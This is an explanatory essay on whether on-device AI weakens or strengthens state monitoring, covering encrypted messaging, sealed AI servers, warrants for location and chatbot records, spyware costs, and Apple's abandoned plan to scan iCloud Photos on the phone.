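# Does AI on Personal Devices Weaken or Strengthen State Monitoring?

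## What on-device AI is and what states need in order to monitor people

On-device AI runs on the user's own phone or computer, so the user doesn't have to send anything to a server. Cloud AI runs on a company's servers, which receive what the user types, says or shows and may keep it. When chatbots became popular, they ran in the cloud because large models need more memory and processing power than a phone has. Smaller models now run on phones and laptops, where they summarise messages, take dictation and index what has appeared on the screen.

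Governments get much of what they learn about private communications from the companies that carry or store them, by warrant, subpoena or informal request. When an AI model processes a message only on the phone, those companies get no additional data. But the model can process anything on the phone, and a state that could query it would gain a new kind of search. Both effects depend on where readable copies of the data exist, how long they exist, and who controls the software that handles them.

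### End-to-end encryption

A message between two phones passes through the company that runs the service, which can read it unless it has further protection. End-to-end encryption scrambles the message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can unscramble it. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*. Each user's device creates a secret key and keeps it. The sender's phone scrambles the text into a form that only the recipient's key can unscramble, the company forwards the scrambled version, and the recipient's phone restores the original.

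End-to-end encryption is meant to prevent anyone except the sender and recipient from learning anything about a message's content, even its first letter. That includes the police and the company that runs the service. A thief who breaks into the company's servers gets scrambled text, and so does a government that orders the company to hand over messages. The encryption does not by itself hide who writes to whom, or when. It also doesn't protect the text once it is decrypted on the recipient's phone, where it has to be readable.

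An AI model needs readable text too, so where it runs matters for any AI feature that works on private messages. Knodel and colleagues recommend running it on the user's own device wherever possible. If it runs elsewhere, they would accept only arrangements in which no third party can see or use the content and the content is used only for that user's request.

### One request, three routes

An AI assistant is a system that reads a user's files, messages or screen and can act through other programs. Suppose someone receives a long message over an encrypted service and asks an AI assistant to summarise it. The sender's and recipient's phones already hold readable copies of the message, which stay there until someone deletes them. Who else gets a readable copy depends on how the assistant processes the message.

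When on-device AI summarizes a message, the phone passes the decrypted text to a model in its own memory, and no company receives a copy of the message. The phone may still send out other information, such as model changes under federated learning, which trains a shared model on many devices without collecting their data.

Products differ in what they leave on the device. Chung and Badhe (2026), who both work for Google, compared the makers' public documentation in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*. Google specifies that Android's built-in model service does not retain the request. Apple's 2025 interface for app developers keeps a transcript of the session, and Chung and Badhe ask for rules on how long it is kept and how it is deleted. Microsoft's Recall, which takes snapshots of a Windows screen so that the user can search them later, stores the picture, the text recognised in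 it and a numerical index as separate items. These records are useful to an investigator who has the device. Chung and Badhe point out that journalists, clinicians and lawyers may face compelled access to local indexes even though the model never sent anything out.

Makers expect these stores to grow. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, describe assistants that draw on a map of connections across a user's emails, messages and calendar. In October 2026 they introduced an isolated vault on Android phones to hold this map, and they plan to run the model inside it too. Only the finished answer is supposed to leave the vault. The design aims to protect the data even when an attacker has taken over the phone's operating system, which would be an important defense against spyware. Someone holding the unlocked phone can presumably still ask the assistant a question.

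When an AI model runs on an ordinary server, the phone encrypts the text for the journey and the company's server decrypts it on arrival. The text then stays unencrypted in the server's memory while the model processes it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). Afterwards the company may keep the request and the answer. How long it keeps them depends on its policy and the laws that bind it, because the technique itself sets no limit. Kerner reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both faced public disputes in 2026 over which customer data their systems had received and retained. Encryption of the original message doesn't protect the text here, because the user's own phone has given the company a version it can read.

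Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2024) and Google's Private AI Compute (November 2025) are attempts to run large models on sealed servers, without leaving a copy of the user's data that the operator can read. The first requirement in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* is that the system use personal data only to fulfil the request. Apple's staff must have no access to the data, even during processing, and none of it may remain in logs or anywhere else after the response is sent.

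Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how the company's system handles a request from a phone. The phone first obtains an anonymous token, which proves that it may use the service but does not identify its owner. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. The phone then checks a cryptographic proof, called an attestation, that the server is genuine, and opens an encrypted channel to it. Within the system, the readable text passes between hardware-isolated machines and the chips that run Google's Gemini model. The system discards the data when the session ends, and Google provides no administrator access, even for emergencies.

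Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that a rogue administrator would have great difficulty extracting anything. They judged the risk of exposure well contained "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google would do this by having the central system that vouches for its servers issue false credentials to an altered server, which would send a copy of the data elsewhere. Only the relay would then make it hard to single out one person. The consultants regard this power as unavoidable. Methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, but an AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks those methods can handle.

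Sealed servers can also have faults. WhatsApp has a comparable system for AI features in its encrypted chats, and Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a security review, eight of them high-severity. In one case, the server's attestation contained nothing to show that it was newly generated. In another, described in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker could have run old chip firmware with publicly known vulnerabilities while the user's app accepted the server as up to date. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, had the app check the chip's patch level against data signed by the chip's manufacturer.

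Google already plans to relax the promise to keep nothing by giving its sealed servers a lasting memory, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*. Google would store each user's context in encrypted form, and only the user's devices would hold the keys. For each request, the sealed server would briefly decrypt the stored context, add anything new and encrypt it again. This would create stored data that a government could seize. The government couldn't read that data without the key, so it would also have a reason to go after the phone that holds it.

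### What phones and laptops can run in late 2026

In June 2026 Apple announced two on-device language models. The smaller has 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The larger has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, and it runs only on Apple's most capable chips. The device keeps all 20 billion in flash storage, alongside photos and apps, and loads the parts that suit the request into working memory.

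Apple gives these sizes in parameters, which can be roughly converted to gigabytes. The 3-billion-parameter model in Apple (2025) used about 2 bits per parameter, so it took up about 0.75 gigabytes, compared with 6 gigabytes at the more usual 16 bits. If the 2026 models use the same compression, the large one needs about 5 gigabytes of storage, and its active part needs between 0.25 and 1 gigabyte of working memory. The text the model is reading takes additional memory.

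A version of Google's small Gemma 4 model runs on the Pixel 10 without a connection. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) lists trip planning, recipe suggestions and control of smart-home devices among its uses. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that an assistant from the AI company Perplexity can now split a task between powerful cloud models and smaller models on the user's Mac, with the confidential parts going to the Mac. The smaller models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

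Harder requests still leave the device. Apple sends image generation, complex reasoning and "agentic tool use", in which the assistant carries out a task through other programs, to Private Cloud Compute. Yagnik (2025) writes in *Private AI Compute* that Google also uses servers because some features need more reasoning and computing power than a phone can supply. The Pixel's voice recorder was one of the first features to use Google's sealed servers, which let it summarise transcripts in more languages. A transcript may therefore be summarised on the phone or on a server, depending on its language.

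It is unclear whether the AI models that run on phones are catching up with those that run on servers. Human graders who compared Apple's small on-device model with its 2025 predecessor preferred the new one on 45.6 percent of prompts and the old one on 23.3 percent. For Apple's main server model, the figures were 64.7 and 8.7 percent. Apple did not publish a direct comparison of the on-device and server models, but by this measure the server model improved more in a year.

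Neither Apple's announcement nor Google's accounts of Private AI Compute give the share of requests that stay on the device. These documents don't support claims that most AI use is, or soon will be, local.

### Software updates

All of this depends on software that the device maker can change. The device maker is the company that controls a device's operating system and its updates. It signs each new version with a secret key and offers it over the network. The device checks the signature and installs the update, often while its owner is asleep. Automatic updates are among the best protections ordinary users have, since few people would fix security holes themselves.

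An update can also change what an AI feature reads, how long it keeps the results and when it uses a server. Microsoft's 2024 redesign of Recall changed how users opt in and how snapshots are isolated and accessed. Chung and Badhe treat such changes as a separate privacy risk, because an audit of one version may not hold for the next. They also note that a fully malicious maker could read local files, ship a hostile update and forge what the user sees, but they exclude that case from their study. An assessment of state monitoring has to include it, because a government may be able to give the maker orders. A government could, for example, order an update that adds client-side scanning to every phone of a given make, so that content on the device is checked against a list or a model that someone other than the user has chosen.

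Sealed servers have a similar point of control. Apple extended its system to Google's data centres in 2026, but according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple devices will trust only server software that Apple has approved. Apple also promises to publish that software for outside inspection, so outsiders might discover a secret change.

### The six parts of monitoring capacity

Surveillance ranges from reading one suspect's messages to scanning a whole population's photos. A technology can hinder one while helping the other, so it is clearer to divide a state's monitoring capacity into six parts.

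| Part | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Whether the state can obtain content in readable form | An ordinary AI server may hold a readable copy of a message that the messaging company cannot read |
| Number of people covered | How many people one measure reaches | A seized phone exposes its owner and the owner's contacts; a company's logs may expose millions of users |
| Cost per person | Staff time, tools and money for each person watched | Opening a locked phone takes specialist work; one more query to a database takes little |
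| Accuracy | How often a search misses its object or flags innocent material | A model mistakes a family photo for illegal material |
| Secrecy | Whether the target or the public finds out | A seizure alerts the phone's owner; a request to a company may not |
| Legal power to compel | What the law lets the state force people and companies to do | A court orders a company to hand over stored requests |

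Local processing most directly affects how many people a state can monitor and how much that costs. Apple argues that data that exists only on users' devices offers no central point of attack, so whoever wants it must go from device to device. That is a serious obstacle to monitoring a million people, but a much smaller one to monitoring a single suspect whose phone the police already have. An update that made every phone search itself would remove the obstacle, because monitoring one more person would cost almost nothing.

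Accuracy matters more as coverage grows. A detector that wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent items causes little trouble in a search of one suspect's 500 photos. But if it scans 10 million innocent photos a day, it produces 10,000 false alarms, which someone has to either review or act on without checking.

Legal power, unlike the other parts, often decides whether a state can use existing technical means. An order to hand over data works only if the recipient has the data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* accordingly claims that a subpoena cannot compel the queries that users send to sealed servers. This seems right for queries the system has already discarded. Future queries are less safe. Anderson and colleagues describe how Google could start copying them if the company as a whole chose to. Whether a government can force a company to do this, and forbid it to tell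 anyone, depends on the country.

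## The case that on-device AI weakens state monitoring

When a phone runs an AI model itself, no company holds the owner's questions or the model's answers, so a court order to the model's developer produces nothing. Investigators need the owner's phone, or the phone of someone the owner wrote to, and they have to start again for each further person. They can no longer get thousands of people's data with one demand to one company. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, similarly argues that the police cannot get data from Google that the company never collected or no longer keeps.

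Police who warn of "going dark" accept this premise. The FBI popularised the phrase for cases in which investigators have legal authority to read something but lack the technical means. It is part of a decades-long dispute over encryption. Knodel and colleagues recount that proposals for police access began with weak encryption standards and moved on to key escrow, in which someone keeps a spare key for the authorities. Under the latest proposals, police would access messages on the device itself.

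### A test with location records

Google has already tried moving a large store of personal data, its users' location records, from its servers to their phones. No AI model was involved, but the same reasoning applies to on-device AI. When Google announced the move in December 2023, both supporters and critics expected it to make the records harder for police to obtain. Witley reported for Bloomberg Law that privacy advocates praised the move, while police and others warned that some cases might take longer or go unsolved.

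Google's Location History logged a phone's position as often as every two minutes if the user had turned the feature on. Police used it through geofence warrants, which named an area and a time period rather than a suspect and required Google to identify the phones that had been there. Malwarebytes' *Supreme Court to decide whether geofence warrants are constitutional* puts the database at 592 million accounts and cites EPIC's finding that Google had to search essentially all of them to answer a single warrant.

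After Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States, according to *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026). In a brief to the US Supreme Court, Google (2026) describes two very broad ones, one covering more than a thousand people attending funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico and another covering large parts of San Francisco for a total of two and a half days. Google challenged both successfully. It has objected to more than 3,000 such warrants since 2022, and in over 2,500 cases the police never replied. Perhaps many of these requests took so little effort to make that they weren't worth defending.

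By July 2025 Google had deleted the location records on its servers or moved them to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. EFF, a digital rights group, had asked for such a change for years.

In June 2026, a year after Google's engineers had stopped the practice, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that police conduct a search under the Constitution when they obtain such records from a company. The case concerned a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia, and the Court left open whether the warrant was good enough. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that Justice Alito, dissenting, thought the Court should not have taken the case because Google's redesign had already ended the method.

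The redesign covered only one company's records. NC Criminal Law points out that many other apps, such as the Starbucks app, still collect locations, so police can serve warrants on those companies instead. On-device AI has the same limitation. A model that summarises messages on the phone does not protect what the phone's owner types into a cloud chatbot.

### What chatbot companies hold

People tell cloud chatbots about their health, their legal troubles and sometimes their crimes, and the companies keep much of it. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, applies a rule about government demands for data, "If you keep it, they will come", to any company that stores user data it can read.

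The first known US federal warrant for ChatGPT data became public in October 2025. Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of several websites that carried child sexual abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and repeated some of his prompts and its answers. The agents did not know his name, so they asked OpenAI to find the account behind those exchanges and provide the user's other conversations, name, address and payment details. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, and the government has since arrested a suspect. Winston & Strawn (2025), a law firm, identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner* and quotes a former federal prosecutor who expects many more such warrants.

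Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was properly narrow, since the prompts and answers were distinctive enough to point to one person, but the capability worries her. If OpenAI can find one account from the text of a prompt, it can probably list every account that entered a given prompt, and police could ask for everyone who had typed a certain question about abortion or a protest. She calls a warrant that seeks whoever typed a prompt a reverse prompt warrant, and she counts the OpenAI warrant as the first known. One that covered many users would let police identify people by the thoughts they typed into a chatbot, as geofence warrants let them identify people by where they had been. OpenAI's rules require a request to identify the accounts it concerns, but the company has not said how it would apply them to a request that matched many users.

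Investigators and prosecutors have used chatbot conversations in other cases too. The FBI used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reports that Florida prosecutors charging a man with two murders cited questions he had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. TechSpot summarises a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, probably an undercount because much evidence never becomes public. TechSpot also describes a federal case in New York in which a financial executive tried to stop prosecutors from reviewing his conversations with Anthropic's Claude about possible defences to fraud charges. The judge ruled against him because Claude is not a lawyer and his lawyers had not told him to consult it.

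Private litigants can also request chat logs from AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to give a man's chat logs to lawyers for his former girlfriend, who was suing the company. Later that month, OpenAI (2026) published a standing procedure for civil subpoenas.

A company that can read conversations can also report them without being asked. OpenAI uses software to flag conversations that suggest danger, and its staff may pass them to the police. TechSpot describes a Florida case in which the company contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. He later pleaded guilty to related charges. A developer whose model runs only on the user's phone would not have seen those conversations, which protects users' privacy but would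 have made the woman less safe in this case.

Two companies' reports show how often governments demand user data. The middle column lists the number of demands for users' messages and the model's answers, and the column before it lists the number of demands for details such as a name or email address.

| Company and period | Account details | Conversations | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
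| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed conversations from 84 accounts in response to 62 of the 75 demands for them. Anthropic complied with both demands it received for conversations, which concerned eight accounts. Anthropic (2026) listed no later figures when it updated its transparency page in July. It reports national security demands separately, after a one-year delay and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

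These numbers are tiny for a service like ChatGPT, which already had some 800 million weekly users in 2025. They show police using chatbot logs against individual suspects, more often each year, rather than mass monitoring. But the stored logs would support much wider searches if courts allowed them, as was true of Google's location records before geofence warrants became routine.

The law gives some protection to data that AI companies hold. Pfefferkorn argues that the US Stored Communications Act requires a warrant for both prompts and answers, because courts have long treated what people type into a website as the content of a communication. The government appears to agree, since the agent who applied for the OpenAI warrant cited that act. OpenAI's policy (2026) is to disclose user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency. But a warrant requirement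 only limits when the state may obtain the data, whereas local processing leaves the company with no copy to hand over, even in countries where a warrant is a formality.

### AI features inside encrypted services

The argument is strongest where people already use end-to-end encryption, because a cloud AI feature can create the readable copy that the encryption was meant to prevent. In a paper first circulated in December 2024, Knodel and colleagues make four recommendations for end-to-end encrypted services, including the preference for local processing described earlier.

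Another recommendation is that companies never use encrypted messages to train a model that other people will use. A trained model's answers depend on its training data, so a stranger could extract parts of someone's messages by asking the right questions. Keeping the model itself secret doesn't prevent this, because the messages leak through its answers.

The remaining two recommendations are that messaging companies should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if outsiders can use message content for AI by default, and that AI features should be off until the user turns them on. Having them off by default matters more for messages than for most data, since one member of a group chat who switches on a cloud assistant may expose what everyone else wrote. Knodel and colleagues also distinguish a built-in assistant, which can routinely send out messages from millions of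 people, from one person's decision to paste a message into ChatGPT.

They tested their rules on Apple's AI features as of early 2025. The features that ran on the phone met the rules on training and processing. Apple's sealed servers did not count as end-to-end encrypted, because they rely on trusted hardware and have to handle readable text. Requests that Apple passed to ChatGPT did worst under the rules, because OpenAI could use them for training if the user had logged in and kept the default settings. Apple also broke the rule on consent by turning its AI features on by default a few months after shipping them switched off.

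Local processing will not always be possible. Most of the world's phones are cheap ones with much less memory and computing power than the phones Apple and Google advertise. An assistant that answers its owner's mail and manages their money would need access to nearly everything on the phone, and often a larger AI model than the phone can run. AI as a whole may therefore send more private data to servers, even while on-device AI keeps some of it on the phone.

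Running an AI assistant locally protects its owner only as long as nobody else can query it. An assistant that can answer any question about its owner is valuable to anyone who is allowed to ask, wherever the model runs.

### The records that local AI leaves behind

Critics of the "no copy to hand over" argument object that the data has moved rather than disappeared. Some local AI features also create new records, and Microsoft's Recall is the clearest example. A web page that someone has read and closed would normally leave at most an entry in the browser's history, but Recall may keep a snapshot of the page that the user can find by describing it.

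Microsoft limits access to this store by tying it to the owner's Windows account and handling the records inside an enclave, a protected area that other programs cannot read. The owner can exclude chosen apps and websites. Microsoft says it does not use its cloud to store or analyze snapshots. If this works as described, a government that asks Microsoft for someone's snapshots will get nothing.

Keeping data on a device may offer less protection against people who have access to that device. Chung and Badhe note that an abuse survivor's partner may be able to search an assistant's history on a shared device. Employers may capture and review what employees do on computers they manage, although the authority to manage a computer does not by itself give an administrator readable snapshots. What a forensic examiner can get depends on whether the machine is locked, whose credentials the examiner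 has and which files the examiner can copy. It is also uncertain whether deleting a snapshot removes the text, index entries and any backups made from it, and Chung and Badhe ask for evidence that it does.

Whether an on-device AI feature reduces what a state can learn depends on what it replaces. Dictating a letter on the phone instead of through a cloud service keeps a copy off a company's servers. Turning on Recall, which is also on-device AI, creates a searchable record of the user's activity without removing data from anywhere else.

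In an audit published in 2026, Chung and Badhe examined how well the makers control four such features: Apple's on-device model for app developers, Apple's sealed servers, Android's built-in model service and Recall. They read 24 of the makers' public documents and rated each feature from 0 to 3 on five kinds of control. A 0 requires positive evidence that a control is missing. A broad policy or setting earns a 1, and a control designed for the particular feature earns a 2. A 3 requires the maker to enforce the control and show that it survives tests and software updates. Where the documents left an important matter open, Chung and Badhe recorded the rating as undetermined.

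| Kind of control | Apple on-device model | Apple sealed servers | Android model service | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the data a task can use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping contexts apart and limiting inferences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory and retention | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Notice and control when data goes to other tools or servers | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
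| Accountability, user control and review of changes | Undetermined | 1 | Undetermined | 1 |

Systems with opposite designs can get the same score. Android's service got a 2 for memory because Google specifies that it does not keep requests, while Recall got a 2 for documenting what it keeps and for how long. That difference would matter a great deal to an investigator with a warrant for the device.

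The fourth row matters most here because if a copy of the data leaves the device, a company has one to hand over. The public documents didn't settle whether users of any of the four features get proper notice when data goes elsewhere. Even Recall, which keeps its snapshots on the computer, has separate routes for requests about web pages, feedback screenshots and diagnostics. This isn't evidence of a leak. Chung and Badhe tested no devices, so they can report what the makers have documented but little about what the software does.

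To check the ratings, one author and one colleague scored the features separately. They agreed on 19 of 20 items, but 12 of the 20 were in rows where every feature had the same rating, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They disagreed only about accountability for Android's service, which their employer makes, and the final table uses the colleague's stricter rating.

A larger gap is that, as mentioned earlier, Chung and Badhe allow for a maker that is careless, sets poor defaults or changes its policies, but not for one that deliberately takes users' data. Their audit therefore covers what outsiders could find on a device, but does not address the risk of secret orders served on the maker.

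### One phone at a time

Police often don't need the AI company's help to read a suspect's chatbot conversations. TechSpot reports that in many cases they find them on the suspect's phone, after asking for permission to search it. "Most people consent," says Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, who thinks they shouldn't. A student at Missouri State University let officers look through his phone after someone had damaged 17 cars on campus. They found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him, and he later pleaded guilty. Running the model on his phone would have helped him only if it had also kept no history.

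Local AI may even save work for investigators who have an unlocked phone. Reading through years of messages takes days, and a good index or assistant could find the relevant ones in minutes. However, the police still have to get the phone first.

Obtaining phones is slower than querying a database. US border officers, who usually need no warrant, searched about 47,000 devices in the 2024 fiscal year, or roughly one for every 9,000 travellers who crossed. Each search took an officer's time, and the traveller usually knew about it. A single geofence warrant made Google search more than 10,000 times as many accounts as there were devices searched at the border that year.

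Private firms sell governments spyware that secretly takes over a phone and copies what is on it, so no one has to seize the device. Encryption does not help, because the phone has already decrypted the messages. The spyware could also copy a local index or chat history. But it is expensive. In 2016 the New York Times reported that the Israeli firm NSO Group charged $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, plus a setup fee of $500,000. At $65,000 a phone, a state would pay $65 billion to watch a million people. Prices have surely changed since, and large customers may get discounts, but prices would have to fall enormously before spyware could replace a company's database.

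Defenders of on-device AI can therefore concede that the data survives and still argue that the state has to choose its targets, because it lacks the resources to search everyone's device. Courts can also check searches of devices more easily than requests to companies. A US officer who wants to search an arrested person's phone generally needs a warrant for that phone, and the owner knows the police have it and can challenge the search. When police go to a company instead, a gag order may keep the user from finding out in time to object.

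The point about cost seems stronger than the point about courts. Officers don't need a judge's approval to search a device if its owner consents, and they usually don't need it at the border. Victims of spyware may never learn that they were targeted. Cost also protects some people more than others. In 2019, WhatsApp accused NSO Group of targeting about 1,400 of its users with spyware, including journalists and human rights activists. A government can afford to read the messages of a few hundred critics, so local processing protects them much less than it protects the millions of people whom the government would never have paid to watch.

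## The case that on-device AI gives states a new way to search

Watching a million people is expensive if the state has to get into a million phones. But a phone that can summarise its owner's messages could also check them for a government and report what it finds, so the government wouldn't have to seize the phone or infect it with spyware. This is called client-side scanning. Because the phone scans a message before encrypting it or after decrypting it, end-to-end encryption still works but doesn't protect against the scan.

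### How a phone searches itself

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, describe how a typical scan for illegal images would work:

1. An organisation that may lawfully hold the images, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, converts them into a list of short codes.
2. The device maker or an app developer adds the list to a software update, which phones install.
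3. The phone computes a code for each of its owner's images.
4. The phone compares that code with the list.
5. If it finds a match, the phone sends a report to a company's server. A second program and perhaps a person check the report, and the company may then tell the police.
6. The organisation adds new codes to the list, and the next update carries them to the phones.

The fifth step needs a reporting channel, which is any way for the result to reach a company or an authority. Some designs have no such channel and only warn the phone's owner. Others alert a child's parents.

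The codes are perceptual hashes, which a program computes so that similar images get similar codes. Resizing a picture or saving it in another format changes its code little or not at all. The company needs only the codes for the comparison, so it doesn't have to hold the illegal pictures.

The phone flags an image X if its code, H(X), differs from at least one listed code in fewer than T digits. Suppose the list contains only the code 10110010 and T is 2.

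| Image on the phone | Its code | Distance from the listed code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the listed image | 10110010 | 0 | Flagged |
| Slightly cropped copy | 10110110 | 1 | Flagged |
| Heavily edited copy | 10001010 | 3 | Missed |
| Photo of a beach | 01001011 | 6 | Not flagged |
| Photo of a dog | 10100010 | 1 | Wrongly flagged |

Raising T to 4 would catch the heavily edited copy, but it would also raise the number of codes that count as a match from 9 to 93 of the 256 possible, so many more innocent photos would match by accident. Real systems use much longer codes, which makes accidental matches far rarer, but the trade-off remains. Microsoft's PhotoDNA accepts codes that are close. Apple's NeuralHash required identical codes, which is equivalent to setting T to 1.

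A list of hashes can find only copies of pictures that someone has already catalogued, but a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, can also flag new ones. Its developer trains it on examples of targeted and innocent images. The phone then uses it to score each new image and flags any that score above a chosen cut-off. iPhones already use a model of this general kind to find faces for the camera to focus on. However, a classifier can flag an innocent photo because of what it shows, such as a child in the bath.

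Text was harder to scan in 2021. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of some 5,000 words for drugs and guns, including slang in several languages, that the European police agency Europol used for keyword searches. Phones that reported anyone who used enough of these words would also report hunters, gun collectors and novelists. Working out what a conversation was about and what the people in it intended was still hard.

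Phones now run language models that summarise conversations, so they can tell at least roughly what people are discussing. This is probably the biggest addition that on-device AI makes to older scanning methods. A hash list could find a known protest poster, whereas a language model could look for people planning to attend the protest, whatever words they used, though it would sometimes be wrong. Cheaper phones could still run only the simpler scans.

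### Apple's plan for iCloud Photos

Apple proposed the first detailed design for client-side scanning in August 2021, to find known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, which stores copies of users' photos on Apple's servers. Other companies scanned photos on their servers, so their software had to examine everyone's photos there. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) presented matching on the phone as more private, because Apple would learn only about accounts that held a collection of known illegal images.

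The phone would check photos only as part of storing them in iCloud Photos. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), it would check no photos for anyone who turned the service off.

Apple could not legally hold the images, so it relied on child safety organisations for the hashes. It planned to use only hashes that at least two organisations, in countries under different governments, had submitted independently. The blog Educated Guesswork explained that Apple would then scramble the hashes with a secret key so that someone who took a phone apart could not read the list. Every iPhone in the world would get the same list as part of its operating system. Apple also planned to publish a fingerprint of the list, which users could compare with the fingerprint on their own phones.

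When a user uploaded a photo, the phone would compute the photo's NeuralHash and compare it with the scrambled list. Apple used a cryptographic method called private set intersection to hide the result from the phone. The phone would put the encrypted result, the photo's hash and a low-resolution copy of the photo into a "safety voucher", which it would upload with the photo.

Each voucher had two layers of encryption. Apple's server could undo the first only if the photo matched the list, and the second only if the account had enough matches. The second layer used threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces that are useless until someone has a set number of them. With a threshold of two, for example, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece could be a point on that line. An observer needs two points to work out where the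 line crosses, and learns nothing about the crossing from just one. Higher thresholds work the same way, with curves instead of a line.

*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) explains why Apple expected to set the first threshold at 30 matches. In a test on 100 million innocent photographs, NeuralHash wrongly matched three. Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, an account with 100,000 photos would produce 0.1 false matches on average, so it would almost never reach 30 by accident.

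Below the threshold, Apple wasn't even supposed to know how many matches an account had, so phones would mix in fake vouchers containing only noise, which the server could not tell from real matches. Above the threshold, the server could open the matching vouchers and see the low-resolution copies. A second, secret hash function would check these copies, mainly to catch innocent images that someone had altered to trigger a match. An Apple employee would then review them. If they showed child sexual abuse, Apple would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with the police.

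### Why Apple dropped the plan

Privacy advocates objected, and Apple paused the plan in September 2021 so it could collect comments and make improvements. It abandoned the plan in December 2022, as IAPP's *Apple to expand encryption in its cloud backups, halts CSAM rollout* reports.

Apple gave fuller reasons the following August, when a campaign group called the Heat Initiative asked it to revive the plan. Apple (2023) replied that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves, and that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". Governments might next want to search encrypted messages or look for political or religious material, and a system built for one country could lead others to demand their own. Apple also pointed out that other companies' scanning systems had wrongly flagged parents for sharing ordinary pictures of their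 babies.

Apple had dismissed the same worry about governments two years earlier. In a 2021 FAQ, it answered "No" to the question of whether governments could force it to add other images to the list, and promised that "we will not accede to any government's request to expand it". By 2023, Apple was asking how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool.

The point about baby pictures is a weaker reason for dropping this particular system. Apple had designed it to match known images, so it should not have flagged a parent's new photo unless the photo's hash happened to match a listed one. The complaint applies much better to classifiers. Apple seems to have concluded that good cryptography could not settle who would control the list. It did not say in its letter that anyone had broken the cryptography.

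### The argument of *Bugs in our Pockets*

*Bugs in our Pockets* calls client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed", and argues that countries that prohibit the bulk interception of messages should prohibit client-side scanning too. The paper rejects the idea that such scanning is a compromise between privacy and policing. Its fourteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent modern encryption.

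A scanner on the phone can search more than messages. Earlier proposals, such as giving the authorities a spare decryption key, would have exposed what people sent to one another. A scanner can also read a note its author never meant to send, or a photo that never left the phone. Apple had limited its scan to uploads, but Abelson and colleagues argue that removing this limit would take only a small change.

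Police normally identify a suspect before asking a court for permission to search, but a scanner on every phone searches everyone to find suspects. Abelson and colleagues accept that scanning one person's device under a court order would fit better with human rights law. They still object to putting a dormant scanner on every phone for police to activate with a warrant, because hackers or a less scrupulous government could activate it too.

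Their argument relies most on how easily someone could change the target. The scanner works the same way whether a listed code stands for an abuse image or a photo of a banned religious leader. Users can't read the codes, and the organisation that supplies them can't publish the images behind them because the images are illegal, so outsiders have trouble finding out what the phone is scanning for. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024) repeat this argument in the journal version of *Bugs in our pockets*, writing that "only policy decisions prevent" the scan from spreading to other images of interest to governments. A software update could extend it to text, voice or video.

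Apple's requirement of two organisations under different governments was meant to solve this problem. Abelson and colleagues reply that governments can cooperate, and ask what Apple would do with a list submitted by both Russia and Belarus. Apple could also drop the requirement under pressure. It had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under the control of a state-owned company, and removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian app store.

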